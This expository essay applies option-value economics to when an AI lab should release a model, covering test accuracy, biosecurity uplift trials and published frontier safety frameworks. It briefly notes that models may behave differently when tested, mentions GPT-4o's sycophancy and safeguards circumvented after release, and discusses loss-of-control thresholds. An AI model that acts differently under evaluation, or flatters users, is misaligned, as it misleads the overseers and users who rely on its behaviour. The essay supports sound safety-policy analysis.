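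Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, see only a weak economic basis for always responding to more uncertainty with more caution, because other effects can outweigh the value of keeping choices open. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied people who decide how much to consume of a substance that may be toxic. They found that the prospect of better science justifies cutting back early only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people set something aside for it. Someone who expects an answer next year can cut back then, and so may have less reason to cut back now. The lab in the example could not limit the harm later, because all of it follows from the release itself.

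## How high should the bar for an irreversible step be, and can uncertainty lower it?

A lab that expects better evidence should release a model only if the benefits exceed the average harm by some margin. The right margin depends on what the lab might learn and what it loses by waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel derived a formula for a similar decision, in which a company can put off an irreversible project. Dixit and Pindyck also set out the formula in their 1994 book.

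### The investment rule

In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) give the example of a canal that would permanently damage Everglades National Park in Florida. The government should build it only if the benefits exceed the costs by a certain amount.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, works through the formula. Let V be what the finished project is worth today, and I the cost of building it, which the company can't recover. The company should invest only once V reaches

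V* = b/(b − 1) × I,

where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

The inputs are:

- r, the risk-free interest rate;
- δ, the payout rate, which is the yearly income from the finished project as a share of its value, and so what the company gives up by waiting a year;
- σ, the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V.

While the company is still waiting, a 1% rise in V makes the opportunity to invest about b% more valuable. As long as the payout rate is positive, b is above 1, so V must exceed I before the company invests.

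If r and δ are both 4%, the terms in r − δ disappear and b = ½ + √(¼ + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04, so b is 2 and the factor b/(b − 1) is also 2, which means the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40%, b is about 1.37 and the factor is about 3.7. Pindyck considers volatilities of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects.

| Factor by which value must exceed cost (r = 4%) | σ = 10% | σ = 20% | σ = 30% | σ = 40% |
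|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout rate of 4% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Payout rate of 8% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Volatility raises the bar because a company that waits can still profit if the project's value rises and can avoid the loss if it falls. Pindyck uses this to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for drilling rights in the mid-1980s while spending less on development. Oil prices had fallen, but future prices had become less certain, which made the right to drill later more valuable.

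A higher payout rate lowers the bar because waiting costs more. The bar also falls if the opportunity might vanish, for example because a competitor's invention makes the product worthless. McDonald and Siegel show that a yearly chance of such a loss has the same effect as a higher interest rate. In the case with a factor of 2, a 10% chance each year would lower it to about 1.5.

### Why the formula fits a lab poorly

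McDonald and Siegel assume that the company knows what the project is worth today and that this value then changes at random. An oil field comes close, since anyone can look up the current price of oil, but its future price is always uncertain.

A lab with an unclear test result is instead uncertain about a fixed fact, whether the model can give material help to an attacker. A good enough test would settle the question, and the lab would then have no reason to keep waiting. It therefore has no volatility to put into the formula. Swings in customer demand would give it a number, but one that measures uncertainty about sales, not danger.

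The lab can still work out a bar for its own case. In the running example, releasing now is better than waiting for the test only if the chance of danger is below one in seven. At that chance, the average harm is 80 ÷ 7, or about 11.4, so the bar is a benefit of 1.75 times the average harm. With a 20% chance of danger, the benefit of 20 is only 1.25 times the average harm, so the lab should wait.

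The result is close to McDonald and Siegel's factor of 2 only by coincidence. If the test were quicker and the lab lost only 2 in benefits by waiting, instead of 10, it should release at once only if the chance of danger were below about 3%. At that threshold, the benefit would be nearly eight times the average harm. A lab that always released when the benefit was at least twice the average harm would release too readily when a good test was days away, and might wait too long when the test was slow.

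### Why only bad news counts

Ben Bernanke found a simpler way to describe the decision while trying to explain why business investment sometimes collapses (*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, 1983). A working paper by Bernanke (1980) gives the rule in words. Applied to a lab, the rule is to release now only if the loss from waiting is greater than the chance that new information will show the release to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

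In the running example, a lab that delays release gives up the first period's benefit of 10. The chance of bad news is 20%. If it comes, a lab that has already released faces a harm of 80 and a remaining benefit of 10, a net loss of 70. Waiting therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 70 = 14, which is 4 more than the benefit it gives up.

In this calculation, the gain from waiting does not depend on how much benefit a safe model would bring in the second period. If that benefit were 30 instead of 10, releasing now would be worth 20 and waiting would be worth 24. The lab would still gain 4 by waiting, because it would get the 30 either way. But if a dangerous model did 160 of harm instead of 80, the gain from waiting would rise from 4 to 20. Economists call this the "bad news principle".

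A high average value is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible step. Bernanke notes that it can be right to make an investment with a small positive value today and postpone one with a very large value, if bad news about the larger one could still arrive. A lab faces the second kind of investment when it expects its next model to be enormously useful but still has an unanswered question about its dangers.

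*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) shows that the principle also holds when profits rise and fall over many periods. A government cap only on profits above the level at which a company would invest would make the project worth less, but the company should still invest at that level.

A lab can leave possible good news out of the comparison between acting now and waiting only if it could still benefit from that news after waiting. If waiting would destroy part of the benefit, that part counts as a loss from waiting.

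### When expected learning favours less caution

Precautions can be irreversible too, as in the OECD's climate example. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that sunk costs, such as the price of scrubbers for a power station's chimneys, are a reason to delay a precaution, while lasting environmental damage is a reason to take it early.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this conflict for pollution that builds up over time. According to Pindyck, Kolstad's work shows that faster learning calls for lower emissions today if controlling them involves no sunk costs. If it does, faster learning may call for either lower or higher emissions.

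A lab can face both kinds of irreversibility after the same test result. A lab that builds a high-security data centre in response to an unclear result cannot recover the money if the model proves safe. If a decisive test were a month away, the lab would have a reason to postpone construction as well as the release. A filter on the model's answers is easier to justify in the meantime, because the lab can remove it.

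Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, looked for a general condition. Let x be the size of a first step, such as how much to pollute, and let p be the set of probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to the possible facts after receiving new information. J(x, p) is the value of the best plan from then on, and Jₓ is how much a slightly larger first step would add to it. Epstein proved that:

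- if Jₓ is concave in p, better expected information calls for a smaller first step, or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is convex in p, it calls for a larger first step, or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is neither, the answer depends on the details of the case.

Better information moves people's beliefs closer to "dangerous" or "safe" without changing the average belief. This spread lowers the average of a concave function of those beliefs and raises the average of a convex one.

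Epstein showed that, for an all-or-nothing choice, expecting better information later can strengthen the case for waiting but never the case for taking the irreversible step. Publishing a model's weights is such a choice, so the prospect of a better test is never a reason to publish sooner.

Many other choices come in degrees, such as how many users to admit or how much longer to train. Climate policy is the most studied example, and there the theory gives no general answer. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, found that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, and derived a different condition under which the prospect of learning calls for lower emissions today.

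Gollier and colleagues explain why the climate case is difficult. People can't quickly remove greenhouse gases from the air, but this limits their later choices only if they would want to remove more than they emit. Otherwise, they can respond to bad news by cutting emissions further. In that case, expecting to learn gives people less reason to worry now, but it also makes their future more variable, because their future will depend on what they learn. Prudent people prepare for that variability by consuming less today.

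This balance is why their condition compares prudence with twice the aversion to risk. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and prudence is P = −v‴/v″, where v is the value people place on later consumption and each prime marks a derivative. If later choices are unconstrained, expected learning reduces early consumption when P ≥ 2A and increases it when P ≤ 2A. Gollier and colleagues proved this for small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes and for one common family of value functions. The result for P ≥ 2A still holds when people can't undo their earlier exposure.

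For the most widely used functions in that family, P ≥ 2A means that relative risk aversion is at most 1. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better learning cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when the exposure was irreversible. With a value of 2, better learning increased early consumption when exposure was reversible and had mixed effects when it was irreversible. Published estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from the theory alone which case applies.

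Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more often than this literature suggests. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an irreversible step may call for caution even when those conditions fail. They consider the true exceptions they examined "somewhat special" and probably unimportant in practice. Fisher helped establish the original result in 1974, and the three openly set out to defend it, but their distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions is fair.

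This dispute matters little for the decision to publish weights. It matters more for a gradual rollout, where a lab that expects to learn soon and can withdraw access in time may have reason to start with more users.

### When delay has permanent costs

A delay can lose more than the benefits of having the release in the meantime. Suppose that in the running example waiting also causes a permanent loss of 5, because security teams lose a head start over attackers. Waiting for the test is then worth 8 − 5 = 3, while releasing now is worth 4, so the lab should release even though the test is as informative as before.

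When the chance of danger is 20%, any permanent loss from waiting above 4 makes releasing now the better choice. A loss of 5 raises the highest chance of danger at which the lab should release from about 14% to about 21%. The benefit of releasing then needs to be only about 1.17 times the average harm, down from 1.75. At a 30% chance of danger, however, the lab should still wait, because waiting is worth 2 even after the loss, while releasing now is worth −4.

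A lab will rarely know how large the loss from delay would be. If it can't find out before it has to decide, it can use the average, so a 10% chance of losing 50 counts as much as a certain loss of 5. Uncertainty can therefore lower the bar for release. A lab that had assumed delay was harmless, then realised it had a small chance of doing great harm, would have more reason to release early.

The lab must also avoid counting a loss twice. The running example already deducts 10 for the benefits that users miss in the first period, so the extra 5 should include only what a later release can't restore. The value of waiting also depends on how the loss arises. If delay instead halved the benefit of releasing a safe model later, from 10 to 5, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as releasing now.

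For security work, the loss from delaying a release depends on how soon attackers will have a similar model. A month's delay takes up little of defenders' head start to find and repair flaws if attackers are a year behind, but most of it if they are six weeks behind. A lab may be able to avoid much of this loss by giving the model to selected defenders while it delays the wider release.

Delays to medical research can also do permanent harm. If a model would help chemists find a drug, releasing the model a month later may delay the drug by a month. Some patients would only be ill for longer, but others would die in that month. The loss is smaller if something else, such as a queue for clinical trials, would have held up the drug anyway. A lab that counts possible deaths from misuse should count these deaths in the same way, by probability as well as number. It would be a mistake to treat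 every cure the model might lead to as lost in a month's delay, because most of those cures would still come.

### The same theory as an argument against early regulation

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies this reasoning to governments. A regulator that waits can still act later with better information, so a new AI law has to be worth more than the flexibility it gives up. Rinehart argues that rushed state laws could lock in mistakes. Rinehart also argues that the United States can already respond to problems through more than 500 AI-related federal rules, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers.

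Under Bernanke's rule, this argument for waiting holds if an early law is likely to prove a costly mistake and little permanent harm will happen in the meantime. Legislators can amend a bad law, though often slowly and after companies have spent money complying with it. Existing powers may be enough for harms that a regulator can stop in time. For example, a recall could take a model off a developer's own service, but it could not retrieve published weights.

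A similar argument took place over climate policy. Times Higher Education reported the Ulphs' paper as showing that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging. The abstract supports the weaker conclusion that Epstein's conditions can't determine whether the prospect of learning justifies deeper cuts today.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, also want to avoid overregulating AI in the short term, but they dispute that a government can wait to prepare. It takes a long time to hire experts, set up secure ways to share information and learn to test models, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious may be too late to respond well. They therefore recommend building that capacity now and introducing reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible, which seems optimistic for mandatory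 testing.

A lab that delays a release has the same problem. If it spends the month only waiting for the test result, it may learn that the model is dangerous and still have no way to release it safely. Building safeguards during that month will give it more choices when the result arrives.

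## How much can more testing reveal, and what shows only in use?

In the running example, a lab that waits one period learns for certain whether its model is dangerous. Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and some dangers may show only once people use a model. Economists who study how fast a society should adopt AI disagree about whether waiting can reveal its dangers, which largely explains why only some of them favour delay.

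### The case for starting slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, later published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's productivity. For example, AI that is better at writing is also better at writing disinformation.

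Let μ be the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it would strike if it were. As long as nothing happens, people become less worried:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming (μ) starts at 20%. If one is coming, it would take 20 years to arrive on average, so the yearly arrival rate (λ) is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, μ would have fallen to about 8%.

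A sector should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × K,

where η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and K is what it would lose if a disaster struck and it couldn't. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one.

Adoption should start slowly because μ is highest at the beginning. At first, only sectors that would suffer little damage should switch, and others should follow as years without a disaster lower μ. If every sector switched immediately, many could not switch back after a disaster.

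In the example, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because it also makes a disaster more damaging, and because a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

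These decades depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, or 9 in the faster-growing one. A lab whose model is already useful loses some of its benefits from the first day of a delay, so it shouldn't expect to wait nearly as long.

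Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. In the running example, a lab that counted only a quarter of the harm would value releasing now at 16 and waiting for a perfect test at 8, so it would release a model it should hold back.

### The case for learning in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only through use. In Gans's two-period version of learning by doing, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology, so if nobody adopts it, people learn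 nothing by waiting.

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 10 per period, but there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 40 in every period of use. On average, the first period of use is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so a planner who could not learn would reject the system. But full use shows whether the system is harmful, and the planner can then stop if it is. The second period is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which makes adopting the system worth 5 in total, compared with 0 for a planner who waits and learns nothing.

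The table gives Gans's results for how the prospect of learning changes the best level of early adoption, compared with a planner who cannot learn.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only in use | More early adoption | Less if the technology looks beneficial on average; possibly more if it looks harmful |
| In the lab | No change | Less if the technology looks beneficial on average; no change if it looks harmful |

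A planner who would otherwise reject a technology may adopt a little of it to learn more, even when adoption is irreversible. This makes sense only if the technology looks no more than slightly harmful, because a high chance of damage outweighs anything the planner could learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning, and they suggest studying experiments in a few sectors. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than their recommendations make them seem. To choose between the recommendations, a lab has to ask how people would discover the particular harm it fears.

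The lab also has to ask whether it would learn of the danger in time. In the example with damage of 40 per period, the damage ends when people stop using the system. In the running example, the harm of 80 happens once and can't be undone, so a lab that learned of the danger from a successful attack would learn too late to prevent it. If releasing now had a negative average value, as it does at a 30% chance of danger, the lab should hold the model back no matter how much it might learn from a release.

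### Which dangers fit which account

Gans expects learning in the lab to work when a test closely matches real use, as it often does for drugs and building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A school trial might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess, which demotivates them, but miss the personalised teaching that develops later. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it.

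Labs can learn about most of the abilities that dangerous-capability evaluations measure through testing, without releasing the model to the public. For example, a lab can test whether its model can break into a practice network, though customers may later find ways to draw out more ability than the tests showed. For biological weapons, a lab has little choice but to rely on tests, because the first clear sign from real use could be an outbreak.

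Other problems are easier to find in use. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear only after OpenAI had released the update to everyone, and the way around Fable 5's safeguards became known only after that model's release. More people will attack a model's safeguards after release than a lab can hire to test them.

The risk of rare attacks is hard to learn about from either testing or use. A trial can't recruit real terrorists, and a period without attacks after release may mean only that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have a 10% chance of leading to an attack in its first three months. Three months without an attack would lower the lab's 20% estimate to only about 18%. Before a lab takes comfort from the absence of incidents, it should work out how likely one would have been by then if the model were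 dangerous.

### What an imperfect test is worth

Suppose the lab in the running example can wait for a test that misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The model is safe and passes in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and is dangerous and passes in 1% (0.2 × 0.05). The lab releases the model if it passes, so it has a 73% chance of getting the benefit of 10 and a 1% chance of causing the harm of 80. Waiting is worth 7.3 − 0.8 = 6.5, which is less than the 8 from a perfect test but more than the 4 from releasing now.

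If the test misses 20% of dangerous models and falsely flags 30% of safe ones, the model is safe and passes in 56% of cases, and is dangerous and passes in 4%. Waiting is then worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. The lab should release now, because what it would learn from the test isn't enough to make up for the delay.

Waiting is worth 8 − 14m − 8f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate, provided that the lab would follow the test's result. Each percentage point of misses lowers this value by 0.14, and each point of false alarms lowers it by 0.08. When the lab sets the score at which this test raises an alarm, it should therefore accept another point of misses only if that removes at least 1.75 points of false alarms.

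The less accurate test also does badly because it takes a whole period. If it took only a tenth of a period, the lab would lose 1 in benefits instead of 10, and waiting would be worth 0.6 × 19 − 3.2 = 8.2. The lab would then do better with this test than with a perfect one that took the full period.

| Test | Misses | False alarms | Benefit lost by waiting | Chance of danger after a pass | Value of waiting |
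|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0% | 8 |
| Good | 5% | 10% | 10 | 1.4% | 6.5 |
| Poor | 20% | 30% | 10 | 6.7% | 2.8 |
| Poor but quick | 20% | 30% | 1 | 6.7% | 8.2 |

### How accurate the biology trials are

Outsiders can rarely work out error rates like these for a lab's own tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no developer's model report fully met its standards for describing chemical and biological tests.

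The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives enough detail to estimate roughly how likely such a trial is to detect an effect of AI. Novices had 39 four-hour sessions to work out their own methods and choose materials without human guidance. The researchers designed the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. But so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

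Suppose such a trial raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the usual standard in statistics. If the lab considers a model dangerous when it triples a novice's odds, waiting for the trial is worth about 3.8, slightly less than releasing now. If the lab considers a doubling dangerous, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 20% to about 14%. Because the benefit is 10 and the harm 80, the lab should release the model in the second period only if that chance is below 12.5%. It would therefore hold the model back whatever the trial found, and waiting would be worth 0.

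However, treating the trial as pass or fail ignores much of what it measured. For instance, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The results also made a very large effect unlikely, which is useful to know because experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks, and only 5.2% did.

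Computer-based trials suggest a much larger effect. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* were 4.16 times more accurate with AI than with the internet alone. A lab that relied on such trials could easily overestimate what a beginner can do with real cells and equipment.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap between a quick warning sign and a full comparison. In their Amazon-led study, people with limited scientific training planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had an AI model and others only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each person had. The experts sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as expert-level, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological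 weapons. A lab that treated expert-level instructions as proof of danger would therefore have raised alarms that the full comparison didn't support. The study measured only planning, so it can't show whether anyone could have carried out the plans.

Outside researchers have since examined participants' conversations with the AI models and their laboratory notebooks to find out why AI helped so little in the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One task required people to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination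 in their last attempt. Another 4 used the wrong method. Of the 29 who used the right combination and method, 12 (41%) succeeded.

This suggests that both bad advice from AI and a lack of practical skill held people back. Some of those who started with the wrong DNA might have failed later anyway, so 41% is probably too high an estimate of how many could do the practical work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the 2025 models made, so a trial of current models could find a larger effect.

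Even a clear result would leave much of the risk uncertain. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. AI models may also behave differently when tested, which makes the tests more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

### Studies that finish after the next model

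When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety framework in February 2026, it wrote that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, some models clearly came close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It therefore added the stronger safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but it concedes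 that its uncertainty made for a weak argument that others should do the same.

According to METR, a team of four took more than a year to set up the laboratory trial, while companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The laboratory work ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and developers launched four new frontier models in that time. Participants got access to GPT-5 with 15 days left and to Claude Opus 4.1 with 4 days left. Hong and colleagues published the results the following February, and Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis came out in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session.

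Cybersecurity trials, like those in biology, can take months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned, describes a trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges and half of the participants used AI. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026. If a lab held back each model for a trial of that length, competitors would often overtake the model before the trial ended.

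A late result can still be useful, especially if it is bad news. If a trial shows that last year's model helped novices build a virus, this year's stronger model probably would too, unless its safeguards are better. But if last year's model turned out to be harmless, a lab can conclude much less about this year's.

METR proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that labs run on every model. If the quick tests predicted the trial results well, a lab could rely on them more until the next trial. The proposal would expose the public to some extra risk for a few months at a time, which METR considers potentially tolerable when misuse is unlikely. METR limits the proposal to meaningfully reversible releases, because a lab must be able to strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial shows that they are too weak. A lab that publishes the weights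 can't do this, so it would need to know before release whether the safeguards are strong enough.

### Paying to learn

A lab can also spend money to learn more while it waits. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, studies a related choice for companies that buy AI systems. They can adopt a system fully now, wait to see how the technology develops, or run a small pilot first. A pilot costs money and brings in no immediate income, but what the company learns makes later adoption more valuable.

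The pilot is better than waiting without one if it costs less than the average amount, discounted to today, by which its lessons would raise the value of the later decision. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full adoption −0.098. A company could pay for a pilot and learn nothing useful, so uncertainty alone does not justify one.

Tewari works for an investment firm that focuses on AI, and the paper is about business returns, not safety. But a lab can use the same comparison to decide how much to pay for a better test. In the running example, a lab with only the poor, slow test would ignore it and release now, which is worth 4. With the good test it could get 6.5 by waiting, so it should pay at most 2.5 for the improvement. Paying up to 3.7, the difference between waiting for the good test and waiting for the poor one, would be a mistake because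 the lab would never have waited for the poor one.

Tewari advises companies to design pilots whose lessons will still be useful after the technology changes, and labs could do the same with their trials. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says that most costs of such trials are fixed, so it is easy to add another AI model once people have been recruited. The trial also measured how often novices succeed with the internet alone, which will change much more slowly than the AI models. An experienced team and a known baseline would make the next trial faster, and may be worth paying for even if the first result arrives too late to affect a release.

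A company should also decide in advance which result would lead it to adopt the system and which would lead it to give up. Tewari warns that a pilot can otherwise become a recurring expense. Gupta and colleagues likewise recommend setting the criteria for danger before a study begins. A lab that does this can't respond to an awkward result by deciding that it needs one more test.

When a danger shows only in use, a limited release can serve as a pilot, but its downsides then include any harm the selected users do.

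## How do published safety frameworks turn a test result into action?

A lab should know what it will do with a test result before it orders the test. For this purpose, many developers have published safety frameworks that link levels of dangerous ability to safeguards, delays and other steps. Judging those links requires some idea of how dangerous a model should look before each step is worth taking.

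### Why cheap steps should come first

Suppose the lab in the running example looks only one period ahead and can also restrict access to selected users. Compared with full release, this reduces the benefit from 10 to 4 and the harm from 80 to 8. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, full release is worth 10 − 80p, restricted access is worth 4 − 8p, and holding the model back is worth 0.

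| Chance that the model is dangerous | 5% | 20% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 6 | −6 | −38 |
| Restricted access | 3.6 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if the chance of danger is below one in twelve (about 8%). Restricted access is best from there up to 50%, and withholding the model is best above that. A lab that ignored restricted access would switch from full release to withholding at 12.5%, and would therefore withhold many models whose restricted release would have had a net benefit.

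Each step is worth taking when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the benefit the step gives up divided by the harm it would prevent from a dangerous model. Restricting access gives up a benefit of 6 and would prevent a harm of 72, so it is worth doing when the chance of danger is above one in twelve. Going from restricted access to no access gives up another 4 but would prevent only another 8, so the chance has to reach one half.

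Reversible steps should also have earlier triggers, because a false alarm does less harm when the lab can undo its response. A lab that restricts a safe model gives up 6 if it can lift the restriction after one period. If the restriction had to last two periods, the lab would give up 12 to prevent the same one-time harm, so it should restrict access only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 17%.

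An early step that gives up little benefit can also postpone one that gives up more. Suppose a filter on the model's answers reduces the benefit by 1 and halves the harm. The lab should add the filter once the chance of danger exceeds 2.5%, and with it in place, can keep the model open to everyone until the chance reaches about 16%.

The right response also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous, and the test then flags the model. If the test misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the chance of danger rises to about 70%, so the lab should hold the model back. If the test misses 20% and wrongly flags 30%, the chance rises only to 40%, and restricted access is better.

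Developers define their thresholds by what a model can do rather than by the probability of danger. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a lab acts at an 8% or a 40% chance of danger, but they can check whether it takes the less burdensome and more reversible steps first.

### What sets off an alarm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. In biology, for example, a model reaches the Tracked level if it helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm, and the Critical level if the expected harm is severe.

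Google DeepMind's alert thresholds can draw on early warning evaluations, expert assessments and other information. The company sets them to warn that a model may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment, so the safety buffer has to cover progress between assessments. For example, if scores rise by 5 points a month and a lab tests every three months, it needs a buffer of at least 15 points. If scores start rising twice as fast, it needs at least 30 points or a test every six weeks. Google DeepMind allows itself to test more often or adjust the alert threshold when progress makes the buffer too small.

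The company can also change an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. This is sensible when the test proved too easy, since later models would otherwise all trigger the same false alarm. But the company makes this judgement when it has a finished model and a reason to release it. Unless it explains what it learned about the test, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is correcting a bad threshold or making an excuse to release the model.

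OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the evidence into automated tests and "deep dives". For the automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives then check those results with slower methods, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory trials. OpenAI runs the automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound on the capability users will eventually get from the model.

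Anthropic has found it difficult to measure a safety buffer. The first version of its policy mentioned a buffer wide enough for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Better tests are worth having, but a longer interval between them needs a wider buffer. Six months had become a long interval by mid-2025, when several new frontier models could appear within two months.

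All three companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and each threshold is defined partly by a speedup that would already have happened. Google DeepMind's first research level applies once AI has substantially accelerated progress. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is that AI has produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and has kept up that pace for several months. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one test is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

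A lab that waits to measure such a speed-up will respond late. OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this problem because their thresholds can also be met before a speed-up is measured. OpenAI's also covers a research agent that outperforms humans. Anthropic's covers a doubling that it only expects, or models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic adds that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. Simple steps such as better record-keeping could then begin well before a lab was sure its research had sped up.

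### What a lab must do at each level

OpenAI's High level covers models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and its Critical level covers those that create a new kind of threat. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The table shows what OpenAI and Google DeepMind require at different stages.

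| Level reached | Further training | Internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Adequate security for the weights | Adequate security | Adequate security and safeguards against misuse |
| Google DeepMind, AI research or loss of control | Adequate security | Adequate security, plus safeguards for high-risk uses | Adequate security and safeguards |
| OpenAI, High | Security controls | Security controls; for cyber models, also safeguards against the model's own actions in large-scale use | Security controls and safeguards |
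| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards and security; a halt until OpenAI has specified what they must achieve | Same | Same |

Google DeepMind does not require extra safeguards against misuse while a model remains inside the company, because it judges that background checks and limits on staff access are enough to prevent misuse by insiders. This seems reasonable for biological misuse, since outsiders can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It works less well for models that can cause harm on their own. For those models, Google DeepMind separately requires safeguards for high-risk internal use.

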